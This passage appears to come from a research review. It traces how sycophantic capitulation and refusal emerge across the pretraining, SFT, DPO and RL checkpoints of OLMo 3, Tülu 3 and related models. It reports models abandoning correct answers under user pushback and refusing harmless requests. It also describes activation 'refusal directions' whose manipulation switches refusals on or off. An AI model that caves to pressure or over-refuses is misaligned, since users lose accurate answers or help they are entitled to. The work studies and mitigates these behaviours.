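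Sycophancy does not arise at the same stage in every lineage. K2-Horizon 3.7B, another open model, already yielded at its first public pretraining checkpoint. Apertus 8B's score stayed low through pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT. Across 29 lineages, the median absolute change from base to final checkpoint was 0.11. The timing in OLMo 3 and Apertus suggests that the stage depends on when the developer adds conversational data, but Huang and Cai did not retrain any model without those data, so this explanation is untested.

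Their second question was whether the same items stay vulnerable throughout training. Two models can yield equally often on average but on different questions. Huang and Cai record the effect of pressure on each of 240 items and call the result an item map. They then ask how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the final model's:

$$I = 1-\frac{\text{SSE}(\text{profile}+\text{map})}{\text{SSE}(\text{profile})}$$

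SSE is the sum of squared prediction errors on items left out of the fitting. The profile is the earlier checkpoint's behavior without pressure, included so that items with generally unstable answers do not inflate the result. A value of 0 means the map adds nothing to the profile, and 1 means perfect prediction.

When the prompt stated an opinion, the base model's map of which questions it yields on scored only 0.03 at predicting the final Tülu 3 8B model's map. The SFT checkpoint's map scored 0.44 and the DPO checkpoint's 0.85. Among other models trained from the same base, the best predictor was Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, at 0.19. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the flip probability from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes 3, which also builds on the Llama 3.1 8B base, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's model. A shared base model is therefore of little use for predicting which questions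 a released model will yield on. In the OLMo 3 RL-Zero runs, which skip SFT and DPO, the base model's map predicted the final map much better, scoring between 0.33 and 0.94.

Earlier checkpoints can help with auditing. Huang and Cai used them to predict which fifth of the items would be most sensitive to pressure in Tülu 3 70B. Predictions from the model's own DPO checkpoint were 90 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for those from a sibling model.

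The sibling comparison cannot separate the effect of the recipe from that of the individual run, since a second model trained with Tülu 3's recipe might also give in on different questions. The DPO checkpoint scores high partly because only a light RLVR stage separates it from the final model. The steps from base to SFT and from SFT to DPO are more informative, since they show that both stages changed which questions were vulnerable.

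### Which disagreements come from the measurement

A fourth study, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), ran pushback tests on the same two lineages and found a large rise in sycophancy at OLMo 3's DPO stage. The table compares the pushback tests. Yang and colleagues' row refers to SycEval.

| Study | First answer | What the user says | Questions counted | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 3 7B Instruct |
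|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The model's own; none in half of the trials | Names a wrong answer, often with invented support | Those the checkpoint first answered correctly | SFT to DPO: 50.9% to 45.1% | SFT to DPO: 60.5% to 63.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | The model's own | Doubts the answer without naming another | Those the checkpoint first answered correctly, sorted by firmness | SFT to DPO: falls | Not tested (OLMo 2 rises) |
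| Blank and colleagues | The model's own | One of 11 challenges of varying force | 1,000 that every model in the study first answered correctly | SFT to DPO: falls slightly | SFT to DPO: 12% to 32% |
| Huang and Cai | Planted by the researchers | States the opposite verdict | All 240 in each set | Base to final, factual claims: 0.06 to 0.12 | Base to final: falls on moral accounts, 0.39 to 0.50 on factual claims |

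DPO reduced capitulation in Tülu 3 in three different tests, whether or not the user named an alternative and regardless of how the researchers chose the questions. In Yang and colleagues' data, capitulation fell in both mathematics (from 27.6 to 23.0 percent) and medicine (from 79.6 to 69.9 percent).

The clearest contradiction about base models comes from a difference in definition. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's base model abandoned 59 percent of its correct answers on SycEval, while Yao and colleagues found that it mostly kept them. SycEval always names a wrong answer, and half of its trials do so before the question, when the model has not yet given an answer to abandon. When Yao and colleagues named an alternative in the second turn, the same base model switched about half of the time, close to the SycEval figure. Their claim that capitulation is largely absent from base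 models therefore applies to objections that name no alternative answer.

The drop in SycEval scores from base to SFT may partly reflect a difference in prompts. Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain transcript in which the words "Revised Answer:" follow the user's objection. This label implies that the answer should change. The post-trained checkpoints received an ordinary chat turn without it. Format affected Huang and Cai's results too. On factual claims, the rise from OLMo 3's base to its Instruct model was 0.11 with plain speaker labels and 0.23 with the chat template.

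Training can appear to increase or reduce sycophancy depending on which questions are used. Between its base and final checkpoints, OLMo 3 7B Instruct became less likely to yield on moral accounts and more likely to yield on factual claims. On SycEval, OLMo 3's DPO stage raised capitulation from 46.9 to 53.5 percent on mathematics but lowered it from 86.7 to 82.2 percent on medicine, for an overall rise of 3.3 points.

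Filtering has a less visible effect, because a rule that keeps only correct first answers selects different questions at each checkpoint. Tülu 3's SFT stage appears to lower SycEval's overall score from 59.0 to 50.9, but capitulation fell only on mathematics, from 54.6 to 27.6 percent, and rose on medicine from 61.2 to 79.6 percent. The overall scores imply that mathematics made up about a third of the base model's trials and 55 percent of the SFT checkpoint's, presumably because SFT improved the model's mathematics. With the base model's mix of questions, the SFT checkpoint would score about 62, slightly higher than the base model.

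The size of the SFT effect on ELEPHANT depends on whether incoherent responses are scored. Base models often wrote incoherent advice, so Yang and colleagues scored only the coherent responses, which made up between 15 and 36 percent of the OLMo 3 base model's responses. With this filter, SFT raised OLMo 3's average by 31 points. Without it, the base score would be 36.9 and the rise 47 points. The increase is large either way, but about a third of the unfiltered rise comes from incoherent responses that the judge did not count as sycophantic.

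The two studies still differ on the size of DPO's effect in OLMo 3. Both tested the same SFT and DPO checkpoints in conversation, so prompt format probably doesn't explain the difference. The SFT checkpoint abandoned 60.5 percent of its correct answers in Yang and colleagues' test and 12 percent in Blank and colleagues'. These starting rates don't fully explain the difference either, although the lower one left more room for an increase. In log-odds, which adjust for the starting rate, DPO's effect was about 0.14 in the first study and 1.24 in the second.

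Both the questions and the challenges could explain the difference. Blank and colleagues used only questions that every model in their study, including one with 0.6 billion parameters, answered correctly, which favors easy questions. An SFT model may usually keep its answers to such questions when challenged, which leaves more room for DPO to weaken that resistance. SycEval's rebuttals also give a specific wrong answer and often a reason for it, which may already lead the SFT checkpoint to change its answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test both OLMo 3 checkpoints using Blank and colleagues' challenges on SycEval's questions, and SycEval's rebuttals on Blank and colleagues' questions.

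## Sycophancy in OLMo 3: separating the preference data from the training objective

Capitulation rose sharply at OLMo 3's DPO stage in one of the pushback tests, but comparing the released checkpoints can't show why, because Ai2 changed both the data and the objective between SFT and DPO. Blank and colleagues retrained the stage to separate their effects. They first varied the preference pairs under DPO, then varied the loss with the pairs held fixed. Each run started from the released SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B Instruct.

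### The two-turn test

The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the user challenges the answer, and the model replies again with a single letter. The 11 challenges range from "Are you sure?" to a blunt order to correct the mistake, and some cite an expert, a textbook or majority opinion. None names another answer. The score is the share of second replies that switch to a wrong option, averaged over the challenges.

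The 1,000 shared questions come from the 1,032 MMLU test questions (out of 14,042) that all 49 checkpoints in the study answered correctly. Many are about marketing or high school psychology.

The capitulation rate rose from 12.5 to 31.6 percent at DPO and remained high after RLVR, at 33.0 percent. The size of the rise at DPO depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. Capitulation rose by 3 to 49 points for 10 of the 11 challenges, and the remaining challenge never changed an answer at either checkpoint.

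Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges that name a wrong answer. Under these, the SFT checkpoint already switched 97.5 percent of the time, and the DPO checkpoint switched 96.7 percent of the time. The rise at DPO therefore applies only to challenges that don't name an answer. This fits the small rise Yang and colleagues measured with rebuttals that name one.

### Why OLMo 3 pairs a strong model with a weak one

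Nearly half of OLMo 3's preference data for the Instruct route, 125,000 pairs, comes from delta learning. In these pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller, wrote every rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses, even if both are worse than what it already writes.

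They tested the idea on something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response on average before training.

| Training | Headings in the training responses | Headings the model wrote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 2 rejected | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 chosen, 3 rejected | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 6.1 |

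SFT moved the model's heading count toward the number in its training examples. DPO moved the count in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, but went far past both, until nearly every word became a heading. When the two responses had the same number of headings, DPO hardly changed the count.

Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar contrast in benchmark scores while developing the Think route of OLMo 3. A 7B SFT checkpoint averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on Qwen3-32B's chosen responses lowered all ten scores and brought the average down to 64.5. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, raised the average to 72.9. Qwen3-32B itself averages 83.2, so imitating a better teacher does not guarantee improvement. The team conjectures that the SFT stage had already used stronger examples than these.

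The Instruct route adds another 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged. The first version of these pairs drew on a pool of mostly strong models, and DPO on them scored no better than DPO on the older OLMo 2 preference data (55.4 against 55.5 on nine benchmarks). The developers suspected that the responses were all too good to differ in a useful way. They then included a weak model's response to every prompt and used the worst response as the rejected one, which raised the average to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4. The developers therefore deliberately widened the quality gap in both halves of the data.

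A strong and a weak model can differ in sycophancy as well as quality, though. On Blank and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6 percent of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6 percent. DPO might transfer both differences.

### The same objective with different pairs

The simplest comparison splits OLMo 3's preference data by source. DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone raised capitulation from 12.5 to 21.1 percent, less than half of the rise in the released checkpoint, which reached 31.6 percent. DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone raised it above the released checkpoint's level, to 38.1 percent according to the study's full list of results or 35 percent according to its text.

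Blank and colleagues then reversed the labels on the delta-learning pairs, so that DPO favored Qwen3-0.6B's responses. Capitulation fell to 0.6 percent, well below the SFT checkpoint's rate. They kept the prompts, the two teacher models and the loss the same, so the direction of the preference determined whether capitulation rose or fell.

The reversed model's MMLU accuracy dropped from 56.3 to 39.3 percent, partly because a fifth of its first answers contained no readable answer letter. It still switched its answer 81.7 percent of the time when a challenge named a wrong answer, so the reversal did not make it resistant to challenges in general.

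To vary the gap between the teachers more finely, Blank and colleagues used nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families to generate new responses to the delta-learning prompts. They trained 15 more students, each on responses from a different pair of teachers in the same family. The table shows some of the results, including those for the original pair.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen teacher's rate (%) | Rejected teacher's rate (%) | Log-ratio of the rates | Student's rate (%) |
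|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B (original) | 13.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 32B over 4B | 13.6 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | −0.2 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B over Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2 | 44.9 | −0.6 | 5.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
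| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B (reversed) | 0.6 | 13.6 | −3.1 | 0.6 |

The chosen teacher's own rate of giving in predicts the student's rate poorly. OLMo 2 32B gives in twice as often as Qwen3-32B, yet the student that learned to prefer OLMo 2 32B's responses over OLMo 2 7B's gave in slightly less often than the SFT checkpoint. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates is a much better predictor, explaining 76 percent of the variance in the students' rates. The GPT-judged data also fit this trend when Blank and colleagues averaged the rates of the many models that supplied responses, weighted by how many each supplied.

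Larger models often give in more on this test, so the log-ratio of the teachers' capitulation rates is correlated with their difference in size. Based on the published rates, this log-ratio gives an R² of about 0.77 across the 15 new pairs and the original, while the log-ratio of the teachers' parameter counts gives a slightly higher R² of about 0.82. The regression therefore cannot separate the effect of the teachers' sycophancy from that of something else that varies with size.

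Two families offer a little evidence because their larger models give in less often than their smaller ones. In OLMo 2, the student gave in more when the smaller model wrote the chosen responses, which favors Blank and colleagues' explanation. In Qwen3, preferring the 14B model's responses raised the student's rate to 24.5 percent, and preferring the 4B model's lowered it to 6.6 percent, the reverse of what the log-ratio predicts. The two Qwen3 teachers differ by only 1.4 points, so the prediction was weak, but the 18-point gap between the students needs another explanation.

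### Where the log-ratio comes from

The regression has a basis in the DPO loss. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, with probabilities p_C and p_R. Take two responses a and b to the same prompt, one from each model, without knowing which wrote which. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a is the chosen one is

$$\Pr(a \text{ chosen})=\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)+p_C(b)\,p_R(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)}-\log\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

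DPO assigns this probability the form σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the implicit reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The two expressions agree when r(y) equals log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), up to a constant for each prompt. That reward fits the labels best, so training moves the student toward

$$\pi_\theta(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

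The student starts from its own distribution and shifts toward responses that C is more likely to write than R, regardless of how often C writes them. This is why a student can end up giving in 38 percent of the time when its chosen teacher gives in only 14 percent.

Now apply the formula to a challenged answer, where the model either gives in or holds. If the teachers give in at rates s_C and s_R, then

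$$\text{odds}_\theta=\text{odds}_{\text{ref}}\times\left(\frac{s_C/(1-s_C)}{s_R/(1-s_R)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When both rates are small, the fraction is close to s_C/s_R, and its logarithm is the quantity in the regression. For the original Qwen3 pair, the exact fraction is about 26. With β = 1, the SFT checkpoint's odds of 1 to 7 would rise to nearly 4 to 1, or 79 percent capitulation, and reversing the labels would lower them to about 0.5 percent. The measured rates were 38.1 and 0.6 percent. The formula predicts the correct direction in both cases but overstates the rise. Close agreement would be surprising, since the runs used a length-normalized loss with β = 5 and made only one pass over the data.

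The argument also has a gap, because the formula describes the best fit on the training prompts, and these include almost no users pushing back on a factual answer. The formula cannot explain why a preference learned on ordinary requests for code, mathematics or advice should carry over to conversations where users do push back. Experiments show that it does carry over, but the log-ratio works as a predictor only to the extent that the student generalizes in the way the teachers differ.

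### The same pairs with different objectives

Blank and colleagues next kept the data the same and changed the loss. They trained the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint to imitate the chosen responses from the whole preference dataset. In separate runs, they trained it with six alternatives to DPO, all of which use both good and bad responses. KTO labels responses individually as desirable or undesirable, while SimPO and ORPO compare the two responses in a pair without a frozen reference model. IPO and the two versions of APO change the loss in other ways.

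| Training on OLMo 3's preference data | Capitulation (%) | Second replies with no readable letter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| DPO (released checkpoint) | 31.6 | 6.1 |
| APO-Zero | 32.4 | 10.7 |
| KTO | 33.6 | 13.9 |
| SimPO | 39.2 | 7.4 |
| IPO | 42.4 | 27.2 |
| ORPO | 44.1 | 0.1 |
| APO-Down | 44.5 | 48.9 |

SFT on the chosen responses recovered 46 percent of DPO's rise in sycophancy, and every contrastive loss matched or exceeded DPO. The figures for APO-Down and IPO are less reliable because those models often failed to give a readable letter. ORPO does not have this problem, and its rate is among the highest. ORPO and SimPO have no reference model, so the rise cannot depend on having one. All seven contrastive methods use the rejected responses, which SFT discards.

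The 8.8-point rise under imitation is still unexplained. Qwen3-32B gives in about as often as the SFT checkpoint, so imitating its responses should have changed little. But the chosen responses in the GPT-judged half came from a pool of 23 models, some of which may give in far more often. Alternatively, further fine-tuning of any kind may make the model more likely to abandon its answers.

### Delta-learning pairs in Tülu 3

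In the released Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, DPO on GPT-4o-rated pairs reduced capitulation from 11.4 to 7.0 percent, and RLVR reduced it further to 5.3 percent. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and DPO prompts but generated new responses by delta learning, using Qwen3-32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, the model capitulated 27.0 percent of the time, compared with 28.6 percent with OLMo 3's preference data.

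This is strong evidence that the pairs matter, since the same prompts and starting model produced a fall with one set of responses and more than a doubling with the other. It also shows that the effect is not limited to OLMo 3's base model. Blank and colleagues could not check whether the log-ratio predicts the fall with the original pairs, because the released data do not identify which model wrote each response.

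When the challenge named a wrong answer, the switch rate fell instead of rising. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint switched 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 61.2 percent after tuning on the original pairs, 59.7 percent on the delta-learning pairs and 60.8 percent on OLMo 3's data. A ceiling cannot explain the difference, because Tülu 3's rate, unlike OLMo 3's, had room to rise. Delta learning made Tülu 3 more likely to drop an answer when someone merely said it was wrong, but less likely to adopt a wrong answer that someone supplied.

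### An interaction, and the runs still missing

The rise can't be attributed to DPO in general, because DPO reduced capitulation with Tülu 3's pairs and nearly eliminated it with the reversed labels. The chosen responses alone don't explain the rise either, since imitating them produced less than half of it.

Three of the Qwen3 students provide the clearest evidence that data and objective interact. All three were trained with DPO on chosen responses written by Qwen3-32B, but a different model wrote the rejected responses for each. The students gave in 15.8 percent of the time when the 14B model wrote the rejected responses, 29.8 percent when the 4B model did, and 38.1 percent when the 0.6B model did, a range of 22 points. SFT on the chosen responses would give the same result in all three cases, apart from random variation, because it never uses the rejected ones.

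Blank and colleagues filled a cell of the two-by-two design that no released lineage contains by running SFT on the preference stage's chosen responses. With the same starting checkpoint and data, the objective accounts for 31.6 − 21.3 = 10.3 points. The comparison is imperfect because the SFT run used five times DPO's learning rate, and the DPO figure comes from Ai2's released checkpoint, which the developers picked after trying several settings.

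Two comparisons are missing. The first is continued SFT from this checkpoint on the original SFT data. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the 8.8-point rise under imitation came from the new responses and how much from more fine-tuning. The second is DPO on the SFT examples with rejected responses added. It would also help to run SFT separately on Qwen3-32B's responses and on Qwen3-0.6B's, since the existing imitation run mixes delta-learning and GPT-judged data. Geng and colleagues ran the equivalent comparison for bold headings. Switching between two and three headings in the chosen responses changed the count by 1.5 under SFT and by 80 under DPO.

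Each configuration also appears only once in the results. The reported 95 percent intervals, mostly within a point of the estimate, cover variation between test trials but not between training runs. The largest differences, such as 38.1 against 0.6, would probably remain with a different seed, but the six-point gap between the two OLMo 2 students may not. That gap is much of the evidence that the teachers' sycophancy, rather than their size, explains the results.

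### A signal spread across the data

Blank and colleagues tried several ways to trace the rise to a few sycophantic examples that could be removed, but none worked. Only 4 percent of the roughly 260,000 pairs contain more than one user turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11. According to a language model that judged every pair, agreement with the user was about equally common in chosen and rejected responses. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6 percent of the time, so on the surface the data favor correcting the user. Removing the 60,000 pairs whose activations best matched the change in behavior did not reduce capitulation.

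The effect of dataset size also points to a diffuse signal, since the behavior takes many pairs to produce but any large sample is enough. With random samples of the delta-learning pairs, capitulation reached 14.3 percent after 10,000 pairs, 27.3 percent after 50,000 and 31.1 percent after 75,000.

Other side effects of the same dataset are easier to trace. The interpretability company Goodfire linked part of a rise in compliance with harmful requests to individual preference pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one did not (Ai2, 2026). There seem to be no such visible examples for sycophancy in OLMo 3.

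### Changing the learning signal

Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, but developers may be reluctant because the OLMo 3 team got its benchmark gains by making the teachers as unequal as possible. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire kept the pairs and changed what the model learns from them. They first confirmed that the obvious remedies fail. Their judge labeled fewer than 1 percent of the replies sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than chosen. Removing 30,000 pairs with an improved probe reduced capitulation only slightly.

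They then added a penalty to DPO. It uses a direction v in the model's activations, which they computed by subtracting the average activation on replies that hold firm from the average on replies that give in. The new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle\,\langle z,v\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

z is the activation at a middle layer, s is the preference margin (how strongly the model favors the chosen response), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first inner product measures how much the margin would change if the activation moved along v, and the second measures how far the activation lies along v. Their product estimates how much the sycophancy direction contributes to the preference. Penalizing it pushes the model to use other features to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. In a run on the delta-learning pairs, Fel and colleagues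 recomputed v every ten steps because the representation shifts during training.

With this penalty, OLMo 3 7B kept capitulation near the SFT level while its preference loss and average on six benchmarks stayed close to those of ordinary DPO. Data filtering, changes to the reward for individual examples, and special prompts during training reduced capitulation only by giving up a similar share of DPO's gains, much as a lower learning rate would. Some other versions of the penalty also failed, including one that adds noise along v, so the result depends on the form of the penalty.

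Blank and colleagues concluded that sycophancy is a feature of preference learning itself, partly because capitulation and accuracy on the preference pairs grew similarly with dataset size. Fel and colleagues showed that a model can fit the same pairs about as well, and gain about as much on benchmarks, without capitulating more often. Training on these pairs with the contrastive loss therefore tends to produce a sycophantic model but can also produce one that isn't.

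The original study was limited to students with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the follow-up, Fel and colleagues also repeated the experiment on two larger models, OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B. DPO increased capitulation in both, though less in the 32B model, and the penalty again kept capitulation near the SFT level.

Both studies measure only whether a model gives up a correct multiple-choice answer under pressure. Fel and colleagues also derived their direction from the same kind of conversations they tested it on, which makes success on that test more likely. Neither study measured whether delta learning makes a model more likely to flatter users or side with their opinions, or whether the penalty would prevent this.

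## Refusal: when it appears and what prepared it

Developers train refusal deliberately, unlike sycophancy. Tülu 3's safety scores depended heavily on the safety examples in its SFT data. Ettinger and colleagues kept about 90,000 prompts from three safety datasets after filtering the SFT data for OLMo 3's Think route. We should therefore expect refusal to appear at SFT, and in the open lineages it mostly does. It is harder to say how much pretraining had already prepared models to refuse, and why later stages with other aims change how often they do.

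### Harmful requests, harmless requests and how to score them

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, usually one that looks like a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to training data. Harmful training requests also contain ordinary wording, and a model can learn to refuse when that wording appears elsewhere. When models refused a harmless request, their internal activations were closer to those produced by this ordinary wording than when they answered one.

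Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, keep the two kinds of refusal apart with two rates:

$$B = P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmless prompt}),\qquad H = P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmful prompt})$$

A model that refuses everything scores 100 percent on both. A rise in H is therefore only good news if B stays low.

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" near the start of the response. A trained classifier such as WildGuard instead takes the request and the whole response as input. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) scored the same responses both ways, and the two methods agreed on 97 to 99 percent of them.

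Other researchers score harm rather than refusal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) had a judge model decide whether each response gave substantive help with a harmful request. This method counts a confused reply as safe even though the model did not refuse. In an audit by Zbib and colleagues, 44 responses to harmful prompts were not effective refusals, but only 25 of these were harmful. Of the other 19, nine mixed refusal with help, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user toward something safe.

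Refusal scores from the same benchmark can measure different things. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports the share of safe prompts refused, while Lu and colleagues report the share of unsafe prompts refused. Lambert and colleagues give a single score that rises with both refusals of unsafe prompts and answers to safe ones.

### Base models that already refuse

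Some base models now refuse harmful requests, although Arditi, Obeso and colleagues wrote in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that base models do not. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, when given 200 harmful requests directly, a Qwen base model refused 97.5 percent, a Llama base model 47.5 percent and a Ministral base model 29.5 percent. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21 percent of a different set of harmful prompts.

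One likely source is pretraining data that already contain refusals or discussions of safety. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a pretraining dataset of dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models whose pretraining included reflections on safety. Before any SFT, on a test designed to elicit harmful completions, the ordinary base model produced them 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.9 and 1.0 percent for the two models trained on reflections. These experiments show that pretraining can have this effect, but not what was in Qwen's pretraining data.

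The starting refusal rate limits how large an increase a stage comparison can find. If a base model already refuses 97.5 percent of the requests in a test, SFT can add at most 2.5 points, however many safety examples the training data contains.

### The refusal direction across checkpoints

Researchers have also looked for refusal inside the model. They run it on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activations, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the refusal direction:

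$$\rho = \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_h} h(x_i^{\text{harm}}) - \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{j=1}^{n_b} h(x_j^{\text{benign}})$$

Here h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer, usually just before the assistant's first token, and n_h and n_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The subtraction always produces some vector, even in a model that never refuses. To test whether the vector is related to refusal, researchers intervene on it and measure how much the refusal rate changes.

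Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, intervened on the refusal direction in the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and the intervention had a negligible effect on it. The SFT and later checkpoints refused nearly all the prompts. The direction already influenced refusal at the SFT checkpoint, but its effect was substantially larger after DPO and after reinforcement learning.

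Counting refusals would have missed the later change because the refusal rate was already near its maximum at SFT. After that stage, the direction and its length hardly changed, but the effect of the intervention grew. Labunets cautions that the checkpoints differ in objective, data and training history, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one stage. The comparison also covers only one small model.

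Du and colleagues tested whether a direction computed in one model works in another. They added the direction to a model's activations while it responded to 100 harmless prompts, and counted how often it refused.

| Source of the added direction | Base model refuses (%) | SFT model refuses (%) | Instruct model refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Base | 59 | 85 | 8 |
| SFT | Not reported | 100 | 98 |
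| Instruct | Not reported | Not reported | 100 |

Surprisingly, adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, even though the two models' directions are very different. Adding it to the Instruct model had almost no such effect, with a refusal rate of 8 percent. The drop might look like an effect of the preference tuning that followed SFT.

That reading doesn't hold, because neither model descends from the other. The SFT model is Ai2's Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint and the Instruct model is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which share only a base model. The difference between 85 and 8 therefore reflects both different recipes and different stages of training. Running the same test on Tülu 3's DPO and final checkpoints would show whether the base direction loses its effect as training proceeds within one lineage.

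In a second test, on harmful prompts, intervening on the base direction left the SFT model's refusal rate at 99 percent. The base direction can therefore trigger refusals in the SFT model but is not needed for them. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. The SFT model's direction transferred better to Meta's model, but only in part. It caused refusals on harmless prompts almost as often as that model's own direction did, but intervening on it had a clearly weaker effect on harmful prompts. The two models, trained separately from the same base, thus have refusal directions that overlap in function but are not interchangeable. The overlap may come from similar safety training or from structure that both models inherited from the base.

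Arditi and colleagues think that pretraining creates a representation that fine-tuning later repurposes for refusal. They took the refusal direction from chat models and compared it with the activations of the corresponding base models. The base activations aligned with it on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, much as in the chat models.

The two results are partly compatible. A base model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in several ways, and fine-tuning may connect only one of them to refusing. But if base activations separate the two kinds of prompt along the chat model's direction, the base model's own difference of means should partly align with that direction, and Du and colleagues found very little similarity between the two. Their choice of the most effective layer and token position for the direction may explain some of the discrepancy, as may the different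 models and prompt formats.

The training method also seems to matter. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse using SFT, SFT on reasoning that justifies the decision, and ORPO, one of the contrastive losses that Blank and colleagues tried for sycophancy. They found that the method, and not only the data, changes how a model computes refusal. The reasoning examples made the most consistent difference, producing a distinct computation in all three models. But that contrast is between two kinds of SFT data, so it doesn't separate the effect of the SFT loss from that of a preference loss.

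### Safety scores after each stage

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues published separate safety scores for each checkpoint. Higher is better on all of these tests.

| Model and test | SFT | DPO | Final, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| 8B, WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| 8B, XSTest (both kinds of prompt) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| 70B, WildGuardTest | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
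| 70B, XSTest (both kinds of prompt) | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |

The 8B model's six-test safety average fell by 5.9 points at DPO, but the loss seems to be concentrated in three of the tests. HarmBench fell by 4 points, WildGuardTest barely moved, and XSTest rose, so the other three must have dropped by an average of about 11 points. XSTest counts answers to harmless prompts, so its rise would fit a model that had become less inclined to refuse in general, but the combined score can't confirm this.

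For OLMo 3 7B, Latif and colleagues measured the share of final answers that gave harmful help on two sets of harmful requests.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe (%) | AILuminate, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Think SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |

SFT improved safety by far the most. DPO then made the models on both routes less safe, and reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, the final Instruct model gave harmful answers twice as often as its SFT checkpoint. Some of the decline in safety after DPO may come from the preference pairs that Goodfire linked to harmful compliance.

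Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and lowered the SORRY-Bench rate from 8.9 to 3.0 percent, after a much larger fall earlier in training. The two routes differ in their data as well as in whether the model reasons before answering, and Latif and colleagues do not attribute the gap between them to reasoning.

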